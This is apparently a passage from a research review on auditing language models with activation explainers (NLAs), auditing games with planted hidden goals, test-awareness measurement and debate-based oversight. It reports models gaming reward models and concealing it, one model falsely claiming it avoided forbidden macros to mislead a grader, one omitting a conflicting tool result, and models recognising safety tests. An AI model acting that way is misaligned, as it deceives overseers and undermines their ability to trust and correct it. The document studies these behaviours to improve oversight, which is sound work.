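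The two sets of results are compatible, because paraphrasing can miss a code of this kind. Suppose a verbalizer always writes "mirror" when the story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned to rebuild the lamp's activation from that word. A careful paraphrase or a French translation will still describe a mirror, and the reconstructor may still rebuild the lamp's activation from it. Such tests detect codes that depend on the choice or order of words, but may miss those that depend on a consistently false claim.

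The sandbox is also far simpler than a real NLA, since it has only a few slots and doesn't have to describe open-ended text. Evidence from larger models is mixed. An NLA that Dingeto trained on Pythia-160M showed the same warning sign, with 48% of its stated words grounded but only 6% true. Denamganaï summarises an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could still use explanations written by another model's verbalizer, though the switch lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the text is therefore usable by another model's reconstructor, but some of what training adds may be useful only to the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer.

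Labels for single features also need a scorer that is independent of the explainer. In 2025, researchers found that language models acting together as explainer and scorer can pass false labels.

Dingeto also tried rewarding a verbalizer directly for grounded claims. The reward went up, but a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before, because the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward. Training the subject model instead worked better. An extra loss term trained it to make chosen facts easy to read from its activations with a probe (a simple linear predictor). In the sandbox, the codes disappeared and the model's predictions were almost as good as before. On Pythia-160M, the share of true words rose from 6% to about 45%, and a separate probe could be used to check claims about the chosen facts. This method requires the ability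 to train the subject model, and it covers only facts chosen in advance. It also shows what an activation stores but not whether the network uses it.

### How much of the text is false

An NLA's explanations can be false even when they are in plain English with no hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these explanations often contain false claims about the text the subject model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source that the passage does not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore advise reading explanations for themes.

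Deleting true claims one at a time worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, even though this difference might have been expected to reduce it.

Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen NLA suggests why the pressure is so weak. The explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), but the audit judged only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims to be grounded. The true share is probably higher, because the method also missed most cases in a control where the answer was known. Still, paraphrasing the explanations barely affected the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mainly on the general subject. Probes recovered the subject from the activation about three times as well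 as specific facts, so the activation may not have contained many of the specifics. The warm start probably makes this worse, because Claude wrote the training lists, including their quotations, after reading the whole snippet, and the verbalizer has to imitate them from a single activation.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B and found that confabulation grows. A separate language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names.

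An index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, and its correlations with the FVE were 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they appear, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated. The share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted, and the share of the text they took up, rose by up to 11 percentage points.

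This conflicts with Anthropic's finding of a flat rate, but the studies used different models and counted different things. Anthropic measured its rate on Claude models, which are probably much larger than the models Lek and colleagues used. Size could matter. In the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted for the 7-billion-weight Qwen and 83% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 76% for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the Anthropic study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted false claims about the text, while Lek and colleagues also counted anything the source doesn't support. An explanation could therefore be marked down for a correct statement about what the model is about to write. This could inflate Lek and colleagues' totals, but it is less likely to explain why they rise.

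Another experiment also found a rise in implausible claims. Denamganaï reports that Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and had a language model judge whether each claim was plausible. With an ordinary warm start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. They also trained an NLA whose warm start taught it to write implausible claims. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible at the end of training, but its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the ordinary NLA's 0.70. The two NLAs met the objective almost equally well with different claims, so what an NLA claims can depend heavily on its warm start.

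### Rewarding a description that narrows the options

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the requirement that the reconstructor output a single activation. A true statement may not help it do so more accurately. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The statement "it points right or left" rules out half the options. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the statement, the same guess has an error of 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which also averages 2, so the statement doesn't reduce the average error even though it is true and informative.

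In general, the lowest average error a reconstructor can reach for a given text is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the text. A detail that narrows the options without changing μ cannot raise the reward.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the real activation along with the text, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the statement "right or left" rules out "up" and leaves "right". The reward is summed over many noise levels, because the text makes little difference when the copy is almost clean, and when the copy is almost pure noise the reconstructor can again only guess an average. In the example, the true statement now earns a reward of about ln 2, or 0.69, the information gained by halving the options.

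The researchers compared the two kinds of training on the same subject models:

| Subject model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard NLA | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard NLA | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
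| Apertus 8B | Standard NLA | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

For the last column, a language model answered the questions from the explanation alone. Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful for this, and they were clearer and made fewer unsupported claims, though most claims were still unsupported. They were slightly worse for predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a prompt, and slightly better for Gemma. Flow-NLA removes one blind spot, but it still rewards any text that helps to recover the activation, whether or not the text is true.

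### Picking out an activation and describing it

Denamganaï tested how much a single false claim affects the reconstruction, using the released Qwen NLA and 40 real chat conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the original explanation and from eight alternative texts, and Denamganaï counted how often the reconstruction from the original was closer to the real activation. When the alternatives were explanations of other conversations, the original's reconstruction was closer in all 320 comparisons. When they were copies of the original with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it was closer in only 60.2%. This part of the test used 35 conversations, and the margin of error runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

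The activation rebuilt from an original explanation is at an angle of about 22 degrees to the real one. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the error is about 0.146. Making one claim false adds an average of 0.06 degrees to the angle, which raises the error by only about half a percent. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim adds 1.78 degrees, far more than making one claim false. Using the explanation of another conversation adds almost 24 degrees and roughly quadruples the error. Training a verbalizer on this error therefore strongly rewards it for getting the conversation right, but hardly at all for getting a detail right.

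The test assumes that the original explanation is true, a weakness Denamganaï acknowledges. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted, so many of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another, in which case the score would not be expected to fall. The 60.2% is therefore good evidence that the score barely changes when a single claim is edited, but weaker evidence about how it changes when that claim was true.

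The text can still contain reliable details when the result on this test is near chance. Lek and colleagues gave a language model questions about pairs of similar sources, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. They compared the probability it gave to the correct answer after reading the right explanation with the probability after reading the other source's explanation. At the start of reinforcement learning, the right explanation typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the wrong one did. Within a few hundred training steps, this rose to between three and eleven times. A reader can therefore get details from the text that barely affect the reconstruction score.

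Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes what the activation does. They imagine an explanation which says that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt activation. An intervention could help distinguish softening bad news from estimating social class, because the two claims predict different changes in the model's behaviour.

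They read Anthropic's deletion experiment in the same way. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. If the score measured truth, both kinds should count as errors, but if it measured closeness to the right activation, deleting the related claims would hurt more. The experiment also tested only claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about what the model was doing.

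Anthropic has some evidence on that second kind of claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet from the earlier work on planning, and the NLA's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to Claude's own. About half the time, the second line then rhymed on "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, they asked Claude for an odd number in a prompt that included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. After they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't specify a number, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. But Claude's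 behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce that behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection, but object that the result would be the same whether the activation encoded a belief about rewards, the task instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The evidence for the description is therefore the change in behaviour, which supports the description only as far as it rules out such alternatives. The reconstruction score adds no further evidence.

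Their argument about the score is convincing, but it doesn't show that most descriptions are wrong. It also leads to a practical test using Anthropic's own method, in which an auditor edits the part of an explanation that describes what the activation does and checks whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does, the auditor adds the difference to the subject model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the description predicts. They also suggest publishing the two parts of each explanation separately and reporting the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate on the rest.

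### Training on the results of interventions

Another approach is to train the explainer on experiments whose results don't depend on any text. Li and colleagues ran their subject model on an input such as "Paris is the capital of", then copied in an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and recorded the new output. They trained explainers to predict whether such a change would alter the output and, if so, what the new output would be. They also trained explainers to predict how removing part of the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B, would affect the output.

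An NLA's text scores well if its partner can use it, and the partner can learn to use false text. Here, a prediction scores well only if it matches what the subject model did. That output is already recorded, so it can't adapt to the explainer as a partner can. A checker can also test the explainer on new questions by running the same kind of experiment. Removing a hint and asking the question again, for example, doesn't require access to the activations.

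The drawback is a much narrower explanation. These explainers answer one type of question about one change at a time, while an NLA's explanation can include something nobody thought to ask about. A correct answer about the hint also doesn't explain how the model used it. And if an intervention puts the network into a state that no real input would produce, the explainer will also learn to predict what happens there, so some of its accuracy can be irrelevant to the network's normal behaviour.

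The same experiments also showed that a more capable explainer isn't always a better one. Li and colleagues found that a model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, on interventions as well as labels. On describing whole activations of Llama 3.1 8B, that model's own labels had a simulation score of 0.50, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large, and 0.21 for the unrelated Qwen3-8B. Part of the gap comes from translating activations between models of different shapes, since better preparation for that step had raised the larger Llama's score from 0.13. But if the pattern holds, the best explainer of a network will often be a copy of that network, which makes it more important that the grades come from a source other than the network or its copy.

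## Audits with a planted answer and audits without one

Researchers can get an answer key that doesn't depend on the explainer by planting the answer themselves. They train a model to hide a rule, a word or a goal, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know the secret, and count how often the auditor finds it. An early benchmark, *FIND* (2023), tested whether agents built from language models could explain functions. The agents could form hypotheses and design experiments to check them, but they failed to explain many of the functions well enough. In more recent tests, researchers hide the answer in a language model's weights.

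### A model trained to please its grader

In 2025 Marks and colleagues created a model for an auditing game, and other researchers have since reused it. It is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that pursues whatever it believes will score highly with its reward model, the network that grades a chatbot's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These include a harmless preference for recipes with chocolate and a harmful aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, rather than only list the habits.

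Earlier successes at this task depended on access to the training data. Auditing agents benefited from an SAE only if the SAE's training text included the fake documents, so the SAE may have served mainly as a way to search for them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the game. With an NLA to describe the model's activations, the agent could find the hidden goal without seeing any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's text for that response, which described the habit as a known reward-model bias. An SAE trained on generic text had features for single habits but none for the idea that connects them.

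The test was not fully blind, because the researchers put the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through, the depth used for the study's other Claude NLAs, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to help them choose the right layer. The researchers also extended the grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, and adjusted it until the grader agreed with their own marks on 22 reports. The old rubric did undervalue such evidence, but the researchers defined success with this kind of tool in mind.

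Results also depended on which training data the agents could search. Agents that could search only the first-stage training text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the NLA gave them no advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there.

### Looking inside compared with asking

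An auditor can often learn a model's secret by questioning it, so finding the secret with a tool that reads the model's internals does not show that the tool was needed. *AuditBench* (2026) compares the two approaches on 56 models with implanted behaviours, including some models also trained not to confess. Its investigator agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these had other models write varied prompts for the model being audited. White-box tools, which read the internals, could help, but some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results.

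In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues control how much an auditor can learn by asking a model to explain its decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. In one scenario, the model decides whether a request violates a policy, and the hidden rule might depend on three of the ten: whether oversight is low, whether logging is off, and whether the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to state their true rule when asked for a reason. Another third weren't trained to explain their decisions, and the rest learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different information.

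The auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten decisions and in most conditions one further clue, such as the model's explanation or the output of a white-box tool. It wrote down a rule, and a second model used the rule to predict up to 90 other decisions. The researchers prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here, I is the information the tool gives about a new decision beyond what the auditor already has from the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the predictions. If I is 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units), the tool can raise their accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

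The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. Most figures have a margin of error of about two points.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
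| SAE features with labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No language model, only a vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model explained itself honestly, asking it was the best method. Otherwise, relevance patching, which scores how much each piece of information contributed to the answer, worked best. Gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the answer, were the next best white-box tool. SAE features and circuit tracing (the method behind the attribution graphs discussed earlier) made no reliable difference.

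The method in the last row needs no access to the model's internals. It is an ordinary program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. Against models with misleading explanations, it did about as well as relevance patching, which does use the internals, because it assumed that the hidden rule was a decision tree. Auditors of a real model seldom know what kind of answer to expect.

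To find out why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a piece of information was part of the hidden rule. The share was 56% for relevance patching and about 2% or less for the SAE methods. The SAE features mostly reflected what the model was reading, whether or not that information affected the decision. This is the same gap as the one between what a neuron encodes and what the network uses.

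### Recalling an answer instead of finding it

Published findings can also serve as an answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six tasks from published analyses of circuits, which are groups of model parts that work together to do one thing. In the best-known task, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent received a list of the parts involved, mostly attention heads (which move information between tokens), and had to work out what each one does. It could write new sentences, see which words a head attends to, and copy activations from one run of the model to another.

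The agent's descriptions often matched the published ones. But a simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and designed no experiments, did about as well. The researchers then asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any results, and it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their published functions. The agent's work had given little sign of this knowledge, since it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and made mistakes in its answers. GPT-5, which judged whether the descriptions matched, also seemed to know the paper.

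To see whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed until the noise level α exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the results, since its accuracy would not have fallen if it had relied on memory alone. It is unclear whether, at lower noise levels, Claude detected the real pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

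A model can sometimes guess a paper's findings without recalling the paper. Before seeing any experiments, Claude described a plausible mechanism for another of the tasks, similar to the published one. Published answers can also be wrong. One paper described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head correctly could lose marks.

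Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the network's output almost unchanged. They scored groupings of heads from −1 to 1. A higher score means that heads are more interchangeable within their group than with heads outside it. Groups from the original papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than chance but usually worse than the experts'. This check can expose a bad grouping, but interchangeable heads could still be described incorrectly.

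### Answers that don't come from the activation

A model that reads activations can also get the right answer from elsewhere. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in which a second model, the verbalizer, receives a subject model's activations and answers questions about them. The questions came from earlier evaluations of such methods and included a country's currency and an athlete's sport.

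As a control, the researchers gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this control answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as the better verbalization method. The other method scored 38%. For Ministral 8B, the control scored 68%, higher than both methods. These questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer has learned anything from the activations beyond what the text said.

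A fairer test needs facts that only the subject model has learned. The researchers invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the subject model on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names, and the better method named the right country 72% of the time. When they instead trained the model on biographies with the attributes shuffled among the people, the figure dropped to 3%. In a third version, with made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question, although the subject model had learned the answers.

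The researchers also reversed the test by training the verbalizer, but not the subject model, on facts about the made-up people. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, because the activations came from a model that had never encountered these facts. The two methods were right between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of attributes, but that list also came from the verbalizer's own training.

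These experiments used earlier methods than NLAs and models of about 8 billion weights, so the error rates may not apply to the audit of Marks and colleagues' model. But the same question arises there, because the NLA started as a copy of that model and its weights already contained knowledge of the fake Oxford paper. When the NLA described a chocolate recipe as a reward-model bias, the description may have come from the activation or from the knowledge in the NLA's weights. The auditor learned the secret either way, but only the first case would show that the subject model was representing the bias while it wrote the recipe. Running the same NLA on activations taken from Claude 3.5 Haiku before the goal was planted would help to distinguish these cases.

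### Blind spots in activation oracles

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that training verbalizers on the subject model's own activations can make things worse, though it seems a sensible remedy if verbalizers tend to miss what they don't already know. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy has a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gives hints without saying it. They then trained one oracle on the original Qwen's activations and others on the copies' activations.

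The effect was largest with copies trained only on the game and willing to give hints. The oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and only 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same word. When the researchers trained a model with both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

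The information still reached the oracle. A simple probe could identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, and removing the effect of fine-tuning from some of its middle layers made the word more probable again. The oracle was a copy of the original Qwen, so it can't have inherited the tendency to conceal the word through its weights. Possibly, the secret word left a trace in nearly all the oracle's training activations but was rarely part of a correct answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

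This would be a serious weakness in an audit, because a hidden goal might also be present all the time. But the effect is not universal. It was much smaller with copies trained to refuse all requests for the word, which were difficult for every oracle. An NLA trained on the activations of Marks and colleagues' model also still revealed the planted goal. An auditor could guard against blind spots by training one reader on the subject model and another on an earlier version, then investigating where they disagree.

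### Audits of models with no answer key

Anthropic has used NLAs on models it was preparing to release, in which nobody had planted an answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and Claude replied in Russian. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's text referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They also found that in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the NLA mentioned the language Claude was about to use long before the switch, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

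The NLA's text suggested that Claude had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that Claude's training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. They searched the data and found examples.

This strongly supports the suspected cause, because anyone with access to the data can read the faulty examples. It supports the NLA's own account less directly, because examples like these could teach a model to form a belief about the user's native language, or just to associate certain cues with a Russian reply. The researchers didn't need to know which the model had learned to find the fault.

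In a second case, they asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text indicated that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the question and later outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

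The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph doesn't test that interpretation, because it traces where 491 came from, not why Claude left out the tool's result. So the graph confirmed the part of the account about arithmetic, but the part about deception, which matters more for safety, is supported only by the NLA.

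The audit of Claude Mythos Preview raised a similar question about motive. The instructions for a task ruled out macros (shortcuts that generate code), but the model used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. The NLA's text described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. The code already shows that the line is false, and the NLA adds a reason the model wrote it. There might be other reasons. For example, the model might have copied a pattern that had earned high marks before.

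Editing the NLA's text tests more directly whether the state it describes affects behaviour. The rabbit-to-mouse edit described earlier worked about half the time, but only when the researchers added a difference to Claude Opus 4.6's activation. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An edit may therefore fail because the auditor chose the wrong layer, even if the description is correct.

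### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention suspecting a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

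No one can look up whether Claude believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the NLA describe the activations at those tokens, and counted the response as "aware" if at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

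They tried three manipulations:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of these Claude never mentioned a test in its response. In ordinary coding sessions the measure was 4%, or two out of 50, and both of those sessions were about designing tests.
- They pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six tests they tried, the measure moved the same way as the push.
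- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they object that this state need not be a belief. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether the prompt is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the manipulations in the same way.

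Anthropic's grading of the descriptions gives this objection some force. Anthropic counted "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known programming benchmark, as aware. A model could recognise that format without concluding that anyone is testing it, much as a person can recognise an exam question in a textbook. Anthropic also checked real conversations that its systems had flagged as harmful, which can resemble safety tests in subject. The measure stayed low on these, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but they probably didn't share the format of a benchmark.

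Format is less of a problem for the second manipulation, because researchers found the direction by comparing a prompt that said a test was under way with a matched prompt that didn't. The result shows that the NLA reports the idea of a test when researchers add it to the activations. But a model can represent that idea without believing it is being tested.

Better evidence would come from prompts whose appearance doesn't match what the model believes about them. A student who pastes an exam question into a chatbot is making a real request that looks like a benchmark. Researchers could also write a natural-looking prompt that contains one credible sign of a test, such as a date or name the model knows to be fictional. If the measure is low for the student's question and high for the natural-looking prompt, artificial appearance is a poor explanation. The distinction matters less for some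 purposes, because if suppressing the state makes a model behave worse, its good behaviour in tests is unreliable whether the state is a belief or a reaction to the format.

The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. A response counts as aware if any of its 50 token descriptions mentions a test, so if 1% of descriptions did so by mistake, independently of one another, 39% of responses would count as aware. With 500 tokens, almost every response would. The percentages can also be too low. On the blackmail test, Claude wrote about its suspicions more often than the measure detected them, partly because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Even tokens next to the written suspicion did not show it. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

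Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's "true thoughts" would treat an NLA finding nothing as proof that nothing is wrong. The blackmail result shows why that would be a mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA checks for test awareness in later audits before release. A rise in measured test awareness from one version to the next would be more informative than a low figure on its own.

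### From planted goals to unknown ones

Anthropic advises treating NLA text as a source of hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best where it is least needed. Researchers could confirm the cause of the language switching by finding the faulty data, but they can check a hidden goal against a known answer only if somebody planted the goal. The value of an audit therefore depends on whether success with planted goals carries over to goals that training produced by accident.

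Zhong and colleagues argue that if a tool can't find a simple decision rule in a small model, it is unlikely to find a subtler goal in a large one. This is plausible but not certain, because a goal that affects much of what a model does might leave more evidence than a rule about buying cars. It is harder to generalize from a tool's successes, because several features of planted goals may make them easier to find than goals that weren't planted.

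The training method affects how hard a planted behaviour is to find. *AuditBench* found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour, and that training models more thoroughly not to confess made auditing harder still. Marks and colleagues' model learned about its biases from synthetic documents, so it may be one of the easier cases. A detection rate measured on goals planted in one way can't be assumed to hold for goals planted in another way, or for goals that emerged by accident.

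Planting can also leave unusual traces. In the guessing-game experiments, a probe could identify a model's secret word even in conversations about something else. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that the probe may have distinguished the individual models rather than the words, because it was trained and tested on the same models. Either way, narrow fine-tuning had left a detectable trace in the activations on unrelated prompts. The researchers could also compare each model with the original Qwen, but if a goal developed gradually throughout training, there may be no earlier version that differs only in the goal.

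A planted goal usually also comes with a description in words. The fake Oxford paper gave Marks and colleagues' model a description of what it was doing, and the NLA repeated parts of it. An accidental goal might never be described in any document. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that activations may contain information that a model is unable to put into words, and that an NLA might miss it.

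The size of this uncertainty matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose the probability that a model has a hidden goal is p before the audit, and an audit finds such a goal with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 10% probability of having a hidden goal before the audit. If the audit finds 80% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers that probability to about 2%. If it finds 80% of planted goals but only 20% of accidental ones, and any hidden goal in this model would be accidental, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%. Tests on planted goals can establish the 80% rate, but they can't show whether the 2% or the 8% applies to a new model.

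Researchers could narrow the gap by planting goals in many ways, including ways closer to ordinary training, and then testing each tool on goals planted by a method its developers have never seen. If the detection rate holds across methods, it is more likely to hold for accidental goals. A sharp fall would suggest that the tool had been detecting signs of the planting. Neither result would be conclusive, because even the most realistic method starts with someone choosing a goal that people can describe.

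## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger systems

Researchers can also get an answer key without planting a goal, by choosing questions whose answers they already know. They give the questions to a judge who can't answer them alone, have a more capable AI system advise the judge, and count how often the judge is right. This work belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems that outperform them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported the encouraging early result that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model or the people alone.

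These experiments mostly concern answers to questions, not interpretations of networks, which limits what they can show. The researchers always know the right answer, whereas nobody knows what goal a network has unless someone planted it. The arguments are about subjects such as stories and computer programs, which people have practice judging, while few people have practice judging claims about activations. A judge who can't tell true from false claims about a short story will probably do no better with claims about a network, so failures are likely to carry over, but successes may not.

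### Two advisers and a hidden story

The best-studied method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, the debate and two answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. Over three rounds, the debaters argued and quoted from the story, and software marked quotes that matched the text as verified.

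For comparison, the researchers gave other judges a single adviser, a set-up called consultancy. The adviser argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and the judge could ask it questions.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Language model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

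A language model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much but not all of the gap for model judges. When human judges with a single adviser made mistakes, it was most often because they had failed to get the key quotes from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply those quotes.

The researchers made both debaters and single advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. Model judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was.

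Debate worked here partly because the judge could rely on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without these quotes, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. A debate about a feature's label could have an equivalent, because either side could cite a text and software could run the subject model on it. It is much less clear what debaters could quote in an argument about a network's goals.

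### Questions with nothing hidden

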